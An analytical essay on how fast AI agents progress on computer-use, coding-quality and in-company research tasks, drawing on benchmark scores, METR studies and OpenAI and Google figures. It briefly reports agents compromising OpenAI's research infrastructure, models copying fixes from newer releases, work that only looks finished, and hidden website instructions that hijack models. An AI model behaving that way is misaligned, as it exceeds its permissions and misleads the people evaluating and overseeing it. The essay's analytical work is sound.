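Anthropic's first computer-using model, released in October 2024, was still at the demonstration stage. The company called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone" (Anthropic, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*), and it scored 14.9% on OSWorld (TechFinitive, *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs*).

Later scores come from a repaired version of the benchmark. XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, describes in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) how it fixed about 300 faults. Websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some grading scripts rejected correct work. In July 2025, the best system scored 60.8% on the repaired tasks.

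The first claim to have passed the human score came that October, when AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported 76.3%. The company had trained its system partly on OSWorld tasks, so the score is a poor guide to how the system would do on tasks it had not practised. The result is also missing from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), an August 2026 copy of the results that XLANG Lab has verified.

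The earliest score above the human figure on that list is 72.6%, from December 2025. Simular (2025) announced it as the first to surpass people, although the margin is less than one task. The company ran ten agents on each task and selected the best result. Its single runs with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0%. Selecting from ten attempts is possible on the benchmark because researchers can copy the virtual machine, but it wouldn't work for a task like paying a bill, where each attempt could make a real payment.

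Single models passed the human score a little later. Dubach's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives that model 72.7%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from February specifies that the company used the repaired version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* claims 75.0%, which The Next Web (2026) reported on 5 March. XLANG Lab's list has no single model above the human score until 20 April, when it shows Kimi K2.6 at 73.1% and Holo3, a model specialised in computer use, at 80.4%.

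Four possible finishes and two possible starts give these transit times:

| First to pass 72.4% | Date | From GPT-4, April 2024 | From Anthropic's first model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any system, by its developer's account | October 2025 | 18 months | 12 months |
| Any system, verified | December 2025 | 20 months | 14 months |
| A single model, by its developer's account | February 2026 | 22 months | 16 months |
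| A single model, verified | April 2026 | 24 months | 18 months |

Every combination gives two years or less, so OSWorld supports the two-year pattern more firmly than HumanEval, whose transit time could be nearly four years.

However, the rise from 12% is partly due to easier test conditions. Xie and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps, while most of the top verified results allowed 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. Image quality also mattered. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, well below the human score, and then 74.0%, just above it, after a single change that let the model see screenshots at full resolution.

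### Students who had never used the software

The 72.4% human score comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before. A model that passes it has done better than capable beginners. Someone who edits images every day would presumably do better than the students on the GIMP tasks, and Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.6 "still lags behind the most skilled humans".

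The students also took the original, faulty test, and XLANG Lab carried their score over to the repaired version without testing people again. Epoch AI assumes that human errors came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks, some of which the lab has since fixed, so people would probably score higher today. If the true figure were 80%, the first verified system to reach it would be Holo3, still 24 months after GPT-4's score. If it were 85%, the date would move to July 2026, 27 months after GPT-4's score. The error doesn't change the result much because scores kept rising quickly after they passed 72%.

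It is less clear that the models reached human level at using a screen. Epoch AI found that a model can complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with commands and short programs. One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can write a few lines of Python to edit the file. This is a legitimate way to do the work. But it uses coding skill, which other benchmarks already measure, so some of the progress on OSWorld may be progress at coding.

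A system that scores above the human level can still be too unreliable to use unsupervised. At 75%, it fails one task in four, and most of these tasks take a person only a few minutes. The scripts check only the final state, not how the system reached it. For one task, which asks for a slightly smaller view of a spreadsheet, Epoch AI found that the script would accept a zoom level of 10%, which makes the cells unreadable. The score also doesn't measure some dangers of real use. Anthropic warns that a malicious website can hide instructions that hijack the model.

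Models may become dependable sooner at narrow, repetitive jobs. OpenAI quotes a customer that ran GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property tax and homeowners' association websites. The model succeeded on the first attempt in 95% of cases, up from 73–79% with earlier models. These figures come from a testimonial in a product announcement, so they deserve some caution. But a company that handles one kind of form thousands of times can test and adjust a system in ways that OSWorld's varied tasks don't allow.

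### OSWorld 2.0 starts again at 20.6%

By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on the repaired benchmark, and XLANG Lab had published a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the earlier benchmark.

In one task, the model has to submit an expense claim. It reads the instructions in a PDF, finds the right amount among messy receipts and traces the order through an email account and a bank's website. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The records also contradict each other at one point, so the model has to ask the user, who is played by a second AI model.

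Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch, completing 20.6% of the tasks. Models forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped final checks, but they rarely had trouble with basic clicking and coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

If the 20.6% score marks a new party-trick stage, the two-year pattern predicts human level in mid-2028. But the benchmark tests the same skill on longer tasks, much as SWE-bench Pro did for bug fixing, so it is not an independent test of the pattern. It also has no clear threshold for human level. Two people completed each task during quality checks, so the tasks are feasible, but the checks did not measure what share of them a typical user would complete.

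The same run of Claude Opus 4.8 also has a partial score of 54.8%, which gives credit for unfinished work. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, such as the right amount in the right field, and the partial score is based on how many of them the final state satisfies. If every checkpoint had equal weight, a system that met 20 out of 27 on every task would have a partial score of 74% without completing any task.

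Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on 3 September, lists only partial-credit scores, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. Astra's score is comparable with the partial-credit score of 54.8% from a little over two months earlier, but not with the 20.6% from that time, which measures full completion. It is also not comparable with the human score on the original OSWorld, which is almost the same number but comes from different tasks and a different scoring method.

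Astra's partial score allows only a rough estimate of its completion rate. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% overall, so it must have earned an average of about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't finish. If Astra earned the same share on its unfinished tasks, it completed about 52%. A stronger model probably gets further before it fails, which would make the true figure lower.

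Even partial scores are comparable only if the systems had the same tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that could type commands as well as click, whereas the main official tests typically allowed only actions on the screen. Yutori does not list the tools that Astra used, and it also sells its own computer-using model. XLANG Lab had not confirmed Astra's score on the official leaderboard, which had not changed since June.

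### The same speed, two years behind

In the spring of 2024, GPT-4o correctly wrote 91% of the short functions in HumanEval but completed at most 11.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) investigated whether such gaps come from slower progress or a later start.

METR converted public scores on nine existing benchmarks into 50% time horizons, using estimates of how long the tasks take people. It ran no new experiments. Where it had results for separate tasks or levels of difficulty, it fitted a curve to them. For OSWorld it had only overall scores, so it used the slope of the curve from its own software tasks and found the horizon that would produce each score.

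These were the results in July 2025:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR also looked at questions about videos, but longer videos were hardly more difficult for models, so a time horizon would have meant little.

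Computer use was improving about as fast as coding, but METR put it about two years behind. If both horizons double every D months and one is g times shorter, the shorter one trails by D × log₂(g) months. A fiftyfold gap and a doubling time of four months give a lag of about 23 months. Its similarity to the two-year transit time is a coincidence. With a doubling time of seven months, the same gap would mean a lag of more than three years.

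When two domains improve at the same rate, tasks in the one that started behind reach each stage later by a constant lag, but take just as long to move from one stage to the next. Self-driving, however, improves more slowly. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only 2.3-fold. A two-year forecast could therefore be right for computer use and far too optimistic for driving, even if both started from the same level.

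METR warned that its estimates were noisy, especially for OSWorld. Its data included few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether horizons in such domains tend to catch up or stagnate. It also expected benchmarks to be easier than real work, since developers can train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score. METR expects horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

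OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough check on whether computer use has kept pace. METR's figures imply a horizon of about two minutes in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* is consistent with this, reporting that the best systems of the time scored a little over 40% on OSWorld's roughly two-minute tasks. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached 27 minutes by June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0's tasks of about 96 minutes, which corresponds to a horizon of about 20 minutes using METR's assumed slope and treating all the tasks as equally long.

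The two numbers are close for such a crude method. Coding horizons had by then passed the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, so the horizon for computer use was still at least 36 times shorter. The gap may have narrowed since. If GPT-6 Astra completed as many as half of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in September, its horizon for computer use was about an hour and a half, roughly twice what the four-month trend implies.

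## Writing code that maintainers would accept

On all the benchmarks so far, a task ends when the result passes an automatic check. In a real project, maintainers still have to read the new code, decide whether to merge it, and look after it afterwards. If their standard is higher than passing the tests, AI will take longer to reach human level by that standard. It matters for the two-year pattern whether the acceptance rate only lags behind test scores or also rises more slowly.

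### Code that works but isn't ready to merge

In August 2025 METR published a small study of this gap, in which it gave 18 issues from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. METR told the agent to test its work and run any formatting checks, but did not show it the tests that came with the developers' fixes.

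The agent passed those tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong core function | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
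| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

For one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, but it counted the characters with new code instead of using the library's existing function, and it added redundant checks. The patch also had too few tests, poor documentation and formatting errors. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

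For the four patches that passed the tests, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical issue. These estimates are rough because METR's staff made them by comparing each patch with the human one, without involving the original developers. The sample is also small. If the true share of mergeable patches were 15%, a sample of 15 would contain none about 9% of the time. Both projects are mature and have strict rules, so other projects might have accepted the same code.

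### What maintainers refused

In METR's larger study, from March 2026, four people who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI.

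The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human patches the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. A score of 100% would mean that they accepted its patches as often as the human ones. This defines human level more clearly than SWE-bench does.

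Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score across the models. These results are much better than the earlier study's none out of 15, but the tasks were also much smaller. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

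Maintainers refused some patches only for poor style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Code quality did not always improve along with test scores. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This could understate the models' performance, since some of SWE-bench's tests reject correct fixes. But when METR had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 issues, they would have accepted a patch for only one issue, so the assumption probably made little difference.

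The comparison with people is less fair, because a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the patch, while the models had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

### Does acceptance rise as fast as the test score?

METR estimated that maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. Its adjusted and unadjusted figures imply that the test score rose about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance about 18. At those rates, going from 20% to 80% would take just over two years on the tests and more than three on maintainer acceptance.

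The evidence for this difference is weak. The estimate of 9.6 points has a standard error of 5.5, so it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Excluding GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it was released, reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's issues alone, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

METR also converted both measures into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes judged by the tests and about 8 minutes judged by maintainers' decisions. Closing that gap takes 2.6 doublings, which is 18 months at seven months per doubling or a little over nine at 3.6 months. If both horizons grow equally fast, acceptance could still take two years to go from demonstration to human level, but it would start 9 to 18 months later. We can't tell from METR's data whether they do, and the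 horizon estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The evidence that acceptance lags behind test results is therefore stronger than the evidence that it rises more slowly.

### Newer models and stricter standards

The newest models in both METR studies are from 2025. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers from 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of those faults scores zero, and other solutions are graded on quality.

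Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50. The model is therefore close to the maintainers' standard on some tasks and far from it on others, which the overall average doesn't show.

One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. Under the benchmark's criteria, this is a reason to reject the patch. No ordinary test would detect the problem, and a less strict maintainer might have accepted it.

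Senior SWE-bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, counts a task as solved only if the solution is correct and meets a senior engineer's standards of taste. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that three models each solved 33 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and together the models solved 55 different tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30.5% of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 39.3%, after the company had removed five tasks because models copied fixes from newer releases of the software. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that progress stops when solutions must also be in good taste.

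### Living with earlier code

Maintainers care about quality partly because they will have to change the code again. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents extend their own programs in 36 problems, each with three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. The next stage adds JavaScript and C++, and later stages add searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that built the first version around the details of Python will have to rewrite much of it.

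An agent solves a stage only if its program passes the hidden tests for that stage and all earlier ones. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no agent solved every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5's score rises to 28.1% if only the new stage's tests count, and to 66.8% if only the tests of that stage's main functions count. The programs usually did most of what the user asked for, but they failed on unusual inputs or broke something that had worked before.

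Newer models have hardly improved on the strictest score. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, or 32 stages, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Nobody has measured how people do, but a careful programmer would probably fail some stages too, because the hidden tests include cases that the instructions don't spell out.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. They gave each function a weight of

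C × √L

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Take a program with one function of 100 lines and 20 paths, and ten functions of 25 lines and two paths each. The long function has a weight of 20 × 10 = 200 and the short ones have 2 × 5 = 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

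Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs, compared with 34% in 473 human-written Python projects. It increased during 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects' histories. The difference in average erosion is better evidence than the difference in how fast it grew, because an agent's stage and a human commit are different amounts of work.

Instructions to avoid wordy and over-engineered code cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, below the human average. In most cases, though, the code still got worse with each stage. Tidier code by this measure also did not make the programs easier for agents to extend correctly, as the share of stages GPT-5.5 solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

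*SWE-Chain* (2026) starts from mature human code instead. In each of its 12 chains, an agent upgrades a real Python package through a series of releases, building each upgrade on the code it wrote for the last one. The chains contain 155 upgrades in total. The best system, running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, and the average for nine systems was 44.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 also broke about 19 previously passing tests for every 81 new-behaviour tests it passed.

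The two benchmarks give very different scores partly because they count different things. SWE-Chain gives credit for each test passed, while in SlopCodeBench a single failed test can make an agent fail a whole stage and all the stages after it. Neither has a human score, so they can't show when agents reach human level, but both show that good results on isolated changes don't fully carry over to a series of changes.

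### Are long tasks harder than the sum of their steps?

A low score on a long task could simply mean that there were more chances to fail. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that makes four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from clean code. If the repairs are independent, it should complete all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, the long task is harder than its steps suggest. They measure the difference with what they call the horizon residual:

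Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In this example, Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A value of zero means the results on the separate steps correctly predicted the whole. A negative value means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it repaired its mistakes.

No study that Peng and colleagues reviewed has made this comparison in full. The closest for bug fixing is *ChainSWE* (2026), in which agents fix several bugs in the same project in sequence. The agent starts each new bug either from code in which the earlier bugs are correctly fixed or from code with its own earlier patches. Peng and colleagues report that average accuracy per bug was 58.9% in the first mode and 36.5% in the second.

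In the second mode, the agents failed 663 times on later bugs, and 318 of those failures were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when they started from correct code. Some of these 318 failures are probably due to chance, since an agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next. But chance alone is unlikely to lower the average by 22 points. Errors in earlier patches made later bugs harder to fix, so a forecast that multiplies the success rates from correct code would be too optimistic.

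Repairs have the opposite effect. The 36% chance of completing 20 steps at 95% each holds only if the agent never corrects an error. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors before moving on, its chance of completing a step correctly is 1 − 0.05 × (1 − r).

| Errors repaired | Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% |
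| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |

In the same model, moving from the party-trick stage to human level would mean going from completing 20% of 20-step projects to completing 80%. To do that, an agent has to cut its unrepaired errors from 7.7% of steps to 1.1%, a sevenfold reduction. For 100-step projects, both error rates are lower, but the reduction is still about sevenfold. Agents would therefore reach each stage later on longer projects but take about as long to get from one to the other, as with METR's curve.

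An agent that fixed none of its errors could achieve that reduction by learning to find and fix six out of seven of them, without making fewer. This is one way progress on long projects could be faster than we would expect from past scores on single tasks.

*SWE-Chain* provides a limited test of repair. When an upgrade caused errors that stopped the program or its tests from running properly, the agent saw the error messages and had one chance to fix them. This chance raised the average share of new-behaviour tests passed from 39.7% to 44.8%. It also reduced damage to old behaviour, from about 46 broken tests for every 54 new ones passed to about 35 for every 65. These errors were the easiest to notice because the agent received messages about them, whereas the errors that spoiled later work in ChainSWE came without warning.

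### Is a project more than its tasks?

These calculations leave out what a programmer learns during a project, which is why Second Thoughts argues that a project is not a bundle of tasks. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, later agents can't use what it learned, such as a better way to test the code. SlopCodeBench and SWE-Chain work roughly this way. The agent starts each stage in a new conversation, with the code but no memory of writing it, so the set-up may explain some of the low scores.

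The blog's author compares two of his own projects. He and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, fixing problems as they came up and keeping the whole system in their heads. His next company spent ten years and about 100 person-years on a system for analysing computer logs. Engineers there had to look at a month of failures and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. He says small projects seldom call for this skill and don't necessarily teach it.

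The post estimates that the time horizon would have to double about 16 times, from two hours, to reach projects of 100 person-years. That would happen around 2035 at seven months per doubling, or in the early 2030s at four months. If he is right that large projects need different skills, the early 2030s could be too soon.

The main reply is that agents can check and revise their own work. Second Thoughts quotes an unpublished forecast's argument that an agent able to divide up a task, notice mistakes and plan can handle much longer tasks by "applying the same skills over and over". Tests that an agent writes also preserve some of what it learned. If it finds that an empty file crashes the program and adds a test for that, the test will fail if a later agent with no memory of the crash reintroduces the fault. But a test can't easily record why the program has a certain design, or that the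 design has become a mistake.

How far this reply holds depends on the quality of the agents' tests. In METR's 2025 study, all four patches that passed the developers' tests included too few tests of their own. Lu and colleagues check for a related fault by running an agent's tests on the original code. Tests that pass there would not have detected the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

Training could improve these habits. METR suggests that quality may lag because developers often train models with automatic checks, which do not reward it. If AI judges can score quality reliably enough for training, quality might improve as quickly as correctness has. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that documentation and tidy code will matter less once AI does most of the maintenance, because they are generally useful as projects grow.

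## Everyday engineering and research inside companies

In every test described so far, someone picked or wrote the tasks. The work people give agents in their jobs comes closer to software work in general, because it includes vague requests and ones that are hard to score. Lee points out that a task at work is often connected to other tasks, that its goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their agents succeed at such work.

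### How OpenAI scored its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains the first detailed figures. They cover tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July of that year. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks range from writing code to answering technical questions and monitoring training runs.

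OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need for them, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. An AI agent then classified each of OpenAI's tasks as a success or a failure. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and dropped any point on its chart that came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If tasks with a clear outcome are also easier, leaving out the uncertain ones makes the agents look better than they are.

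Success rates generally rose over the seven months, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person stepped in at least once. A one-line correction counts the same as an hour of help in this figure.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This does not mean that the system usually succeeds at such tasks, so it could still be at the party-trick stage on the longest ones.

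### From March to October

OpenAI's November update has the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), but it reports how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a direct estimate of the transit time, here the time a success rate takes to rise from 20% to 80%. On METR's curve, if the time horizon doubles at a steady pace, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, rises by the same amount each month for tasks of a given length. It has to rise by 2.77 for p to go from 20% to 80%. In the seven months from March to October, it rose by 1.05 for the shorter tasks and 1.28 for the longer ones. At those rates, the transit would take 18 to 19 months for the shorter tasks and about 15 months for the longer ones.

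At face value, progress on everyday work at OpenAI fits the two-year pattern or is slightly faster. In March, agents were near the demonstration stage on both groups of tasks. If the pace holds, they will complete 80% of the tasks in each group by about September 2027. But seven months is a short period to extrapolate from, and nobody has published how often OpenAI's own staff complete such tasks, so 80% is only a stand-in for human level.

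The averages also combine very different kinds of work. Three of the success rates below come from OpenAI, and the other two from a Russian account of the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Agents succeeded on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
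| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Within the same company, agents therefore succeed close to 80% of the time on some kinds of work and are still near the demonstration stage on others. Their success rates are low on the kinds that most resemble ordinary software engineering, although models score highly on coding benchmarks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

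This unevenness makes the overall trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise might come from changes in what researchers delegate. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks and code for running models the other 80%, agents would succeed at 36% overall at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September post found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

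### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In November 2026 the technology writer Naam used the companies' data to argue, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use.

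The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, announced on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). According to Naam, the chart closely resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

For comparison, Naam estimated how the companies' latest models would score on METR's benchmark. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point increase in the index. He estimated horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his own figures for the two companies.

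Part of this gap arises because the 33-fold figure compares Naam's OpenAI figure, an adjusted estimate, with a projection rather than a measurement. The longest 80% horizon on his version of METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times his OpenAI figure. Newer models would probably score higher, so 15 may be too low.

Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, the benchmark of long tasks in many code repositories, and that Argon agents are helping Google convert programs of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust. This is possible even with a short horizon, because a team can divide such a conversion into small pieces and catch the failures.

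The size of the gap depends on the success rate that Naam chose. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with each task placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. GPT-5 had almost the same horizon on METR's benchmark 14 months earlier, in August 2025. Faisal reported a horizon of about 40 hours for METR's November update, which is 18 times as long. At 3.6 months per doubling, that difference corresponds to 15 months of progress, so at a 50% success rate everyday work looks a little more than a year behind the benchmark.

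### Why the level is so low

If agents are 33 times worse at everyday work but improve just as fast, with a doubling every 3.6 months, they reach each stage about 18 months later, but the time from demonstration to human level stays the same, as with computer use. That time would lengthen only if they improved more slowly.

Differences in human speed could explain much of the size of these gaps. METR mostly timed capable newcomers, while a company might judge a task by how long it would take someone who knows the code. Naam accepts that an expert could be as much as ten times faster, but replies correctly that his gaps are larger than that. Even so, a tenfold difference would reduce them to factors of about 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and dividing the OpenAI gap by those numbers leaves a factor of between about 7 and 2.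 This explanation works only if the companies' estimates are for people who already know the code.

The estimates could also be wrong. When METR had engineers fix four bugs that reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes each, three took longer, one of them 84 minutes. If OpenAI's estimates are too short by a similar amount, so are its agents' estimated horizons. An error that stays the same over time and across task lengths doesn't affect the doubling time.

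Ambiguous or impossible requests lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. On OpenAI's unadjusted October figures, the fitted curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which happens to match Naam's adjusted estimate. If 10% of the requests were impossible, the agents' success rates on the remaining tasks would be 51% and 39%, instead of 46% and 35%, and the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes, nearly three times the unadjusted figure but still far short of nine hours.

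### Is the gap widening?

Naam also argues that everyday work is falling further behind the benchmarks. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark-based projections. According to the Russian account, OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index. If five points correspond to one doubling, their benchmark horizon should double about every 3.7 months, or slightly more than double between June and October.

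OpenAI's March and October figures lead to different answers depending on whether one fits a curve with a separate slope for each month or the same slope for both. Nguyen and Fithian found that using the same slope worked better for METR's data.

| Slope of the curve | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| Different in each month | 51 to 133 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes |
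| The same in both months | 37 to 150 minutes | 7 to 28 minutes |

With different slopes, the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months, which supports Naam, and the 50% horizon doubles every five. With a shared slope, both double every three and a half months, about as fast as on METR's benchmark. Two groups of tasks are too few to decide between these fits. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. Naam's estimates are better evidence about the 80% horizon because they use OpenAI's month-by-month results, but they cover only four months.

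Even a real slowdown in the measured horizon might not mean that agents were improving more slowly. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. If tasks of a given length also become harder, the success rate rises less than it would on a fixed set of tasks, such as a benchmark. This would affect the horizon's trend as well as its level.

If requests became increasingly vague, the 50% horizon would grow quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moved, as in the fit with different slopes. Suppose that agents' horizons on sound tasks quadrupled between March and October, but the share of hopeless requests rose from 5% to 15%. To complete 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed at 84% of the sound ones in March and 94% in October. On the shared-slope curve, the rise in hopeless requests would cancel almost all the growth in the 80% horizon, but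 less than a quarter of the growth in the 50% horizon. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has published the share of hopeless requests month by month.

The working environment also changed in the middle of Naam's period. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and in August moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments. Agents may have failed at some tasks because familiar tools and permissions had changed. If so, progress should pick up once the environment is stable.

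Other changes could make progress look faster than it is. Researchers may learn to avoid giving agents the kinds of tasks they fail at, or may delegate more monitoring, as in the example above. The AI classifier's error could also grow if agents get better at producing work that only looks finished. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

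The evidence for a large gap in level is therefore good, although differences in human speed may account for most of the gap. The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. To test properly whether it is widening, OpenAI could save a random sample of one month's requests, with the code as it was then, and give the same requests to each new model. It could also time a few of its researchers on those requests to get the missing human score.

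### From completed tasks to time saved

An agent can be worth using long before it reaches human level. Suppose that instructing an agent and checking its work takes a fraction v of the time a person would need to do the task alone. The agent succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes every failed task from scratch. The expected time, as a fraction of the time without AI, is

v + (1 − p)

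If v is 30%, a task on which agents succeed 25% of the time takes 105% as long as before, so delegating it wastes time. At a success rate of 46% it takes 84% as long, and at 79% it takes 51%. Delegation saves time whenever the success rate p is greater than v, so a tool can start saving time while it still fails more often than it succeeds.

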